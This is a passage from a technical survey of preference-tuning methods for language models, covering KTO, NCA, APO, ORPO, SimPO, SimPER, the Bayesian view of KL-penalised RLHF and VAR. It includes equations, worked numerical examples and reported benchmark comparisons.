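Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's effect on training shrinks to zero as its log-ratio moves far from the reference point in either direction. In the worked step above, the third response is labelled good, but the policy gives it a far lower probability than the reference model does. The label may be wrong, in which case the small weight helps.

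The Zephyr results offer some support for this explanation. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log \sigma$ makes KTO give the largest weights to badly misjudged examples, as DPO does, and this lowered scores by 11 points in maths and 9 in reasoning. But the change affects every example, not just mislabelled ones, and Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test it by adding wrong labels to the data.

The third response might instead be correct but hard to learn. KTO cannot distinguish these cases, so it may underfit by leaving out difficult examples that the policy needs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data when this is a risk. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, with the same log-ratios, would raise the third response's weight from 15% to 97% of the maximum. The researchers expect DPO to do better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions,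 and KTO to do better otherwise.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also consider annotators who contradict one another. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer another, but the reference model gives the majority's choice a probability of only 1% and the other response 99%. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum raises the majority's choice to only 37%, so the policy still usually produces the response that most annotators rejected. KTO with equal weights keeps raising the probability of the majority's choice, which they present as an advantage in the worst case.

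However, with equal weights, KTO pushes up any response that most people label good, whether the share is 55% or 99%. A larger majority makes the push stronger, but the push has no finite stopping point in either case, whereas DPO and IPO stop at a gap between responses that reflects how divided the annotators are. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

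### Noise contrastive alignment

KTO is a pointwise loss, which scores each response separately. DPO and IPO are pairwise because they depend only on the gap between two responses' scores. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice between pointwise and pairwise losses affects output quality more than the kind of score a loss uses. A pointwise loss can also address likelihood displacement, which DPO and IPO permit.

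Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, designed noise contrastive alignment (NCA) for this purpose. It turns tuning into a guessing game. A response comes with equal probability from the reference model or from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and a classifier has to guess which. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it came from $\pi^*$ is

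$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The classifier therefore needs only a log-ratio, and the trainable policy can supply it. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, so Chen and colleagues take existing responses and give more weight to those with higher rewards. For $K$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_K$, the loss is

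$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ w_i \log \sigma(\beta a_i) + \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma(-\beta a_i) \right], \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

where $a_i$ is the log-ratio of response $i$ and $\alpha$ is the weight on the KL penalty, the role that $\beta$ has in RLHF. In NCA, $\beta$ scales the log-ratio, as in DPO. The first term pushes each response up according to its reward, and the second pushes every response down equally.

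For A, B and C with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the weights $w_i$ are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Only C's weight exceeds 1/3, so C rises and the others fall. The loss is lowest at log-ratios of −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69, where the gaps of 1 match the differences in reward. All three log-ratios are 0.28 below the true optimum because the loss counts the responses equally, whereas the reference model produces A most often.

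With comparisons instead of rewards, the preferred response takes all the weight in the first term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\beta a_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta a_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta a_l)$$

The terms in $a_w$ are lowest at $a_w = (\log 2)/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the target for the preferred response is twice its original probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is about 1,000 times the original, which is possible for a long text because its original probability is tiny. Any fall in the preferred response's probability raises the loss, however far the rejected response's probability falls. The loss sets no lower limit on the rejected response's probability.

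Chen and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B on UltraInteract, a set of comparisons for reasoning tasks. During training, the probability of preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. On eight tests of reasoning, coding and maths, the smaller model's average rose from 24.5% to 35.7% with NCA and to 25.5% with DPO. The larger model's average rose from 56.3% to 57.9% with NCA but fell to 50.1% with DPO. They suggest that NCA helps most when the preferred response is a correct answer that the policy should stay close to.

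NCA's advantage was small for general instructions. Trained on UltraFeedback, where it could use GPT-4's ratings of all four responses per prompt, NCA scored 7.52 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 7.34 for DPO and 7.12 for KTO. On AlpacaEval, KTO had the highest win rate of the three, at 91.9%.

### Anchored preference optimisation

Raising the probability of preferred responses helps only if they are better than what the policy already writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If a policy usually writes responses worth 9 out of 10, training it to imitate a response worth 8 because it beat one worth 6 could make the policy worse. They warn that KTO has this problem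 too, since a response that is good for a weak model may be poor for a strong one.

Their anchored preference optimisation (APO) lets the developer choose which way the preferred response should move:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta a_w) + \sigma(\beta a_l) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\beta a_w) - \sigma(\beta a_w - \beta a_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits data that are better than the policy's outputs. Apart from a constant, it is the same as KTO on paired data with equal weights and the reference point fixed at 0. APO-down suits data that are worse than the policy's outputs. At the start of training, its two terms cancel for the preferred response, so only the rejected one is pushed down. Once a gap opens between the two log-ratios, the second term weakens and the preferred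 response's probability falls as well, but by less. APO-down is not strictly pointwise, because its second term depends on this gap. In both losses, $\beta$ sets how far the log-ratios move before the updates shrink.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. For one, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to the model's own responses, and the revised versions counted as preferred. The table gives the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at each run's best point.

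| Source of preferred responses | DPO | KTO (paired version) | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| The policy itself | +4.00 | +2.45 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions | +0.55 | +2.15 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own responses | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The first three rows fit the theory. APO-down did best with weaker data, and APO-zero did best when the preferred responses were at least slightly better than the policy's usual output. In the last row, all four methods made the model worse, while further SFT on the preferred responses improved it by 2.45 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between GPT-4 Turbo's responses and the policy's, which the losses can exploit. The size of APO-zero's lead is uncertain. On a later version of the benchmark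 with different questions, it gained 5.95 points from the revised responses, compared with 5.05 for DPO.

### Use in released models

Hugging Face used APO to tune SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes APO as more stable than DPO and reports that it also did better in internal tests. For the mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For the other mode, Hugging Face used an existing set of comparisons.

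APO improved results in maths, science, coding, chat, instruction following and other languages. Performance on very long inputs got worse. Hugging Face traced this mainly to an earlier stage of training, though the APO data also contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. Averaging the tuned model with an earlier version, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, recovered the lost performance.

According to the playbook, the developers chose the APO-zero loss after comparing several alternatives. It raised scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT model, not over DPO. The training data for this comparison targeted instruction following. Hugging Face also found that values of $\beta$ below 0.1 left the model worse than SFT alone. The playbook attributes this to the model staying too close to the reference model, but in APO-zero a lower $\beta$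 lets the policy move further away before the updates fade, so excessive drift is a more likely cause.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) compared KTO, NCA and DPO for tuning Eurus, a family of open reasoning models. KTO and NCA improved results on all five maths benchmarks, while DPO worsened results on most benchmarks and failed altogether on the 70-billion-parameter model. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results but is not independent confirmation, since the two papers share a dataset and two authors.

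SmolLM3 and Eurus were both trained on pairs, so their developers chose pointwise losses for the results rather than because they had only single labels. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts it to image generators. PMPO, another method for unpaired labels, can learn from only good or only bad examples. Pointwise losses have not displaced DPO, though. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, used DPO after reinforcement learning, and the DPO stage raised the average benchmark score at both sizes.

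## ORPO and SimPO, which train without a reference model

DPO, IPO, KTO and NCA all need a frozen reference model to score every training response. At 70 billion parameters, this second copy of the model takes up 70 to 140 GB of memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It also raises the number of forward passes per pair from two to four.

Removing the reference model saves only a modest amount of time and memory. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured about 20% less run time and 10% less memory than standard DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the time and memory used in training goes to computing gradients and updating the policy, and the frozen reference model requires neither. DPO can also use as little memory as a reference-free method if the developer runs the reference model separately.

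Meng and colleagues also object that DPO trains the log-ratio, while the finished model generates text from its own probabilities alone. In the three-response example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.5 and C 0.2. Suppose annotators prefer C, and training raises C's log-ratio to 0.5 above A's. DPO now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still only 0.66 times as likely to generate C as A. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's log-ratios ranked correctly, Meng and colleagues found that the policy gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token in almost half.

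This is partly how DPO should behave, since its optimum combines the annotators' preferences with the reference model's probabilities. The average log-probability per token also only approximates what generation uses. Beam search uses it directly to rank candidate texts, but a model that samples one token at a time produces each response according to its total probability.

### ORPO adds a penalty to supervised fine-tuning

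In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. They had noticed that when they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, the probability of the rejected responses rose too. The rejected responses are also dialogue, which SFT trains the model to write, and the SFT loss has no term that lowers their probability.

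ORPO adds that push. It first converts the average log-probability into a typical probability per token, $P$, and then into odds:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

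The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response. The second term falls as the preferred response's odds rise relative to the rejected one's. ORPO has no $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda$ values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models.

Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −60, while the rejected one has 150 tokens and a log-probability of −150. The average log-probabilities per token are −1.2 and −1.0, so $P$ is 0.30 and 0.37, and the odds are 0.43 and 0.58. The SFT term is 1.20 and the odds-ratio term is 0.85. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gradient update raises the preferred response's average log-probability with a weight of 1.08 and lowers the rejected one's with a weight of 0.09. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT with a mild penalty, as Hong and colleagues intended.

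ORPO uses an odds ratio rather than a probability ratio to keep the penalty mild. If $P$ is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.3 for the rejected one, the log of the probability ratio is 0.69 and the log of the odds ratio is 1.25. The loss is therefore lower with the odds ratio, and suppressing the rejected response further can reduce it by less. This advantage disappears when both probabilities are small, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal.

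The odds amplify updates more when a response has a high probability, although Hong and colleagues say this happens when the probability is low. The amplifying factor is $1/(1-P)$, which is 1.4 when $P = 0.3$ and 10 when $P = 0.9$.

### SimPO compares averages and adds a margin

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), the method that Meng and colleagues proposed, keeps the SFT stage and DPO's pairwise loss but changes the score. They introduced it as a practical design. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, later showed how to derive most of it by replacing RLHF's KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, $\mathcal{H}$:

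$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The optimum is now proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$, with no reference probability. The remaining steps are the same as in DPO and lead to

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi^*(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

This is equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference model. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\alpha = 1$, their optimal probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 under the original reference model. But for a language model, a uniform reference makes a random string of tokens as likely as a sentence, so the derivation doesn't explain why a policy trained with SimPO keeps writing sensible text.

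SimPO makes two further changes, which do not follow from the derivation. It divides each log-probability by the response's length and subtracts a margin, $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses. In SimPO, $\beta$ scales these averages and does not tie the policy to a reference model. Meng and colleagues generally recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

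With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the preferred response reaches the margin when its average log-probability is $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$ higher than the rejected one's. At that point the loss still pushes the gap wider with half its maximum strength, and, as in DPO, it keeps falling as the gap grows. The margin is therefore not a stopping point like IPO's target, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the loss as pushing until the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$.

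*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) rewrites SimPO as DPO with a different reference distribution. That distribution depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the policy does and can't act as a fixed reference.

### The effect of length normalisation

Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so short responses tend to have higher totals. In the example above, the 50-token answer has a higher total than the 150-token answer (−60 against −150) but a lower average per token (−1.2 against −1.0).

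Now suppose annotators preferred the longer answer. With a loss based on totals, training would have to make it $e^{90}$ times more likely, relative to the shorter one, just for the two to be equally likely. Across many such pairs, this inflates the probability the policy gives to long texts. With averages, the longer answer already scores 0.2 higher. In SimPO with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression inside the sigmoid is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$, so the pair gets 65% of the maximum push.

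Normalisation also changes how much each token counts. DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, so a 150-token response has three times the total weight of a 50-token one. SimPO gives both responses the same total weight.

Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the normalisation from SimPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The policy then produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation and 0.34 with it. For DPO it was 0.59, probably because the reference model's length bias cancels part of the policy's.

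*AlphaDPO* (2024) obtained better results without normalisation. SimPO without normalisation had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in three of four settings and was 1.9 points behind in the fourth. Normalisation may therefore matter less when $\beta$ and the data suit the unnormalised loss.

In Meng and colleagues' tests, adding length normalisation to DPO raised its win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on the first Mistral model, almost matching SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on the second. Only the first model's dataset had a systematic length difference between preferred and rejected responses. Much of SimPO's advantage on that model seems to come from normalisation rather than from removing the reference model. *AlphaPO* (2025) credits ORPO with introducing length normalisation and notes that Tülu's developers adopted it after SimPO.

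### What the two papers reported in 2024

Hong and colleagues trained ORPO directly on base models, using UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, their best Mistral model had a win rate of 12.2%, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-β, which uses SFT followed by DPO. The margin of error was about one point for each. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached 6.4% with ORPO and 0.8% with SFT and DPO. Llama-2-7B reached 9.4% with ORPO, ahead of Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions. The researchers' own DPO version of Llama-2 produced output they could not evaluate, so their DPO baselines may have been poor.

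In smaller tests on Anthropic-HH, a reward model scored ORPO's responses against DPO's. ORPO won 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. Its responses to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's, but its responses to different prompts varied more.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods and tuned the settings for each. For the "Base" models, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback. For the "Instruct" models, they started from released chat models, generated five responses to each prompt and used a small reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

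| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

ORPO started from the SFT models here, which gave better results than starting from the base models. This weakens the case for merging SFT and preference tuning into one stage. SimPO's lead over DPO shrank in some respects when a stronger reward model labelled the data. On Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO's length-corrected win rate was 53.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO, but both had a raw win rate of 47.5%.

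SimPO did worse in maths. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 3 Base scored 46.3% after SFT, 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. ORPO raised the score to 50.0%, and Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to its SFT term.

The best model in the SimPO paper, a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models, it rose from 36th to 25th place and was the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in September 2024. This improvement is much smaller than the automated AlpacaEval score suggests.

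### SimPER removes the remaining settings

SimPO replaces the reference model with a margin that developers have to tune. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, found that the best margin varied between models, and proposed a loss with no settings at all. It uses perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which is the inverse of ORPO's $P$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right) + \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)$$

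In the running example, the perplexity is 3.32 for the 50-token answer and 2.72 for the 150-token answer. If annotators preferred the shorter answer, the loss is $-0.30 + 0.37 = 0.07$. Developers still have to choose a learning rate and how long to train.

SimPER is a pointwise loss, because each response has its own term. The weight on a response's average log-probability is $P$, here 0.30 upwards for the preferred response and 0.37 downwards for the rejected one. The downward push fades as a rejected response becomes less likely, and is only 0.02 at an average log-probability of −4. Xiao and colleagues argue that this limits likelihood displacement, and in their training runs the probability of preferred responses fell less than under SimPO. The drawback, similar to KTO's, is that a good response with very low probability under the policy also gets almost no push.

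They also argue that SimPER, leaving aside length normalisation, approximately minimises the total variation distance between the policy and the preferred responses. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A policy that never produces A, and produces B and C with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, is only 0.18 from the RLHF optimum, although the forward KL divergence is infinite. SimPER can therefore ignore rare responses that SFT would have to cover.

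On the four models in the table above, SimPER's win rates were 22.4%, 37.8%, 25.2% and 48.5%, all higher than SimPO's. On GSM8K, it scored 51.0% with Llama 3 Base, 19.5 points above SimPO. The baseline win rates are identical to Meng and colleagues', so they probably came from the earlier paper rather than from new runs. At least one set of baseline scores looks like a copying error, because DPO and SimPO have identical scores on four tests for Mistral Instruct, including 35.25% on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues had reported 40.33% for DPO on that test, slightly above SimPER's 40.11%.

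Xiao and colleagues also added a reference model to SimPER. Most scores fell, though a few rose slightly. Llama 3 Base's score on GSM8K fell from 51.0% to 45.2%.

### What holds the policy in place

Meng and colleagues argue that a model trained with SimPO stays fairly close to its starting point because the learning rate is low, the training data is varied, and large models tend to retain what they have already learned. They trained for one pass through the data, which worked best for every method they tested. They acknowledge that a model could still, in principle, reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

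The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a large effect on Llama 3 Instruct:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The highest learning rate gave the best chat score but lowered the maths score by 21 points. Meng and colleagues had released the model trained at that rate, and they investigated the drop after users complained. Gemma 2 did not show this trade-off, and they could not explain why.

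Çağatan and Akgün found a similar pattern when they trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which works well for DPO, SimPO over-optimised with every margin they tried, and larger margins made it worse. SimPO performed well at 0.0000002. The margin therefore cannot replace a low learning rate, because it encourages separation between responses but does not limit how far the policy moves. In Meng and colleagues' tests, raising the margin $\gamma$ kept improving the ranking of unseen pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell.

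An SFT term, as in ORPO, is another form of control. Adding one to SimPO raised Llama 3 Instruct's GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

Critics say that without a reference model the policy will drift. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that SimNPO, a version of SimPO for making models forget information, often moved the model far from its original state and made it much less useful. However, SimNPO's forgetting loss only lowers the probability of responses, so it is a harsher test than training on preference pairs.

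In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compare the methods more directly. They tuned Phi-3 Medium on safety data with DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO, searching many settings for each. At its best settings, SimPO drifted about as far from the SFT model per token as DPO did. Its KL divergence summed over each response was 21% lower than DPO's, but its responses were 23% shorter, so the divergence per token works out at about 0.47 for SimPO and 0.46 for DPO. Length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model, drifted least, at about 0.40. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend it when keeping the model's other abilities matters, though SimPO scored higher on most of their measures.

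A stronger reply is that DPO's reference model does little to hold the policy in place either. Rearranging the DPO loss shows that the reference model acts as a separate margin for each pair, equal to

$$\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

DPO requires a wider gap between the two responses when the reference model already favours the preferred one, and a narrower gap when it favours the rejected one. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this makes training less sensitive to wrong labels, since the required margin is lower when a label contradicts the reference model. *AlphaPO*, by contrast, argues that SimPO's constant margin handles noisy labels better. Çağatan and Akgün found that the reference margin stayed within a narrow range during DPO training, which suggests that a constant could replace it, but they plotted batch averages, which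 would hide variation between pairs.

The case for a reference model is stronger in on-policy training. Çağatan and Akgün compared RLHF's KL penalty with the entropy bonus from their derivation of SimPO, on Pythia models of three sizes. Training was stable with the KL penalty at a learning rate of 0.000001, but all the models over-optimised at that rate with the entropy bonus, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at one-twentieth of that rate. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and so pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus can reward further movement. Each configuration had only one run, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with all six strengths of the bonus.

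## Reward-weighted training towards a Bayesian posterior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the KL penalty is what makes RLHF's objective sensible, rather than just a safeguard added to reward maximisation. In their account, the reference model is a prior, the reward is evidence, and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the distribution obtained by updating the prior on the evidence. If tuning means approximating a posterior, reinforcement learning is only one way to do it, and supervised fine-tuning on weighted examples is another.

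### Rewards as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each response by the probability of the evidence given that response. Korbak and colleagues take the evidence to be a yes-or-no event, such as "this response is inoffensive", and set its probability to $e^{r}$, which requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the three-response example can become −2, −1 and 0.

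| Response | Prior | Shifted reward | Probability of "yes" | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The posterior is the same as RLHF's optimum at $\beta = 1$. We can sample from it by generating responses with the reference model and keeping A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. About 38% of the responses are kept, and these follow the posterior. For other values of $\beta$, the probability of "yes" is $e^{r/\beta}$, so setting $\beta = 0.1$ is like seeing the same evidence ten times.

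Divided by $\beta$, the identity behind RLHF's optimum is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

With the shifted rewards, $Z(x)$ is the overall probability of "yes" under the reference model, which is 0.38 in the example. The objective is therefore a lower bound on $\log Z(x)$, and raising this bound brings the policy closer to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference.

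### Collapse without the KL term

Average reward is the sum of each response's probability times its reward. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C therefore always adds 0.02, however much probability C already has, so average reward is highest when the policy only produces C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied. Better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent the collapse, because maximising even a perfect reward has the same result.

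Average reward doesn't distinguish between responses that tie for the highest reward. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies this case with a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. A policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same average reward as one that spreads its outputs over all the correct answers. With a KL penalty, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers as $\beta$ shrinks, so in theory the policy keeps the reference model's variety of correct answers.

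A real policy may be unable to represent that target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so the last token could not depend directly on the first. At $\beta = 0.1$, training with the KL penalty put 97% of the probability on the sequence 0, 0, 0, although nine sequences are correct. The policy with the lowest forward KL from the ideal target stayed much closer to it, but its outputs were correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model. When the policy can't match the target, minimising forward KL can therefore preserve variety but leave most outputs incorrect.

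*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the average-reward objective, but describes the KL term as counteracting the pressure towards collapse without removing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of reaching that outcome, which makes the policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The KL term then only controls how close the policy stays to the reference model.

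### Separating the target from the training method

Korbak and colleagues divide tuning into modelling, which means defining the target distribution, and inference, which means finding a way to sample from it. A poor result can come from the wrong target or from a poor approximation of the right one. For a chatbot that must never swear, the target could be the reference model with all swearing removed. A developer could approximate it by training, or by discarding outputs that contain swearing and generating again.

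The target does not have to come from a reward, and some methods learn it directly from comparisons. Inference can also take several forms, such as the expectation–maximisation used in PMPO. An earlier method, generative distributional control, minimised forward KL and obtained results comparable to RLHF's. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works because it matches a distribution, since matching succeeds without reward maximisation, which fails on its own. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), develops the point further, treating RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

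Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

### VAR turns the posterior into example weights

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, propose Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), which keeps RLHF's target but minimises forward KL:

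$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. Minimising the second is ordinary SFT on responses from $\pi^*$, but nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly. VAR therefore uses importance sampling, which takes samples from one distribution and weights them to represent another. Each response from the reference model gets the weight $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and by the formula for the optimum this ratio is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The loss becomes

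$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In VAR, $\beta$ controls how unequal the weights are. At $\beta = 1$, the weights for A, B and C are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65. Suppose the reference model writes 100 responses: 50 A, 30 B and 20 C. Weighting changes these counts to about 18, 29 and 53, and SFT on the weighted counts reproduces the posterior.

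### Why positive weights may help stability

Every VAR weight is positive, so the loss cannot fall below zero. If a bad response had a negative weight, training could lower the loss without limit by making that response less likely. Du and colleagues blame such negative weights for the instability of DPO and related methods.

This criticism only partly applies to DPO. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, but this effect weakens as the gap between the log-ratios grows, and its loss also has a lower limit of zero. The main difference is that VAR never directly lowers the probability of any response. In the example, A becomes less likely only because B and C have larger weights and the probabilities must sum to one.

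The drawback of that protection is that if a prompt's only training response is A, the VAR loss for that prompt is lowest when the policy always answers A, even if A is bad. A's weight affects only how much the prompt counts relative to others. DPO could use the same bad response as a negative example.

Du and colleagues also misidentify the minimum in their appendix, where they write that the loss reaches zero when the policy always produces the response with the highest weight. In the three-response example, that policy would have an infinite loss, because it gives A and B no probability. The lowest loss is about 1.00, at the posterior.

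### Testing the in-batch normaliser

VAR still needs $Z(x)$, which cancels out in DPO. It estimates this sum from the responses in the same training batch of size $B$:

$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)\, e^{r(x_i,\,y_j)/\beta}$$

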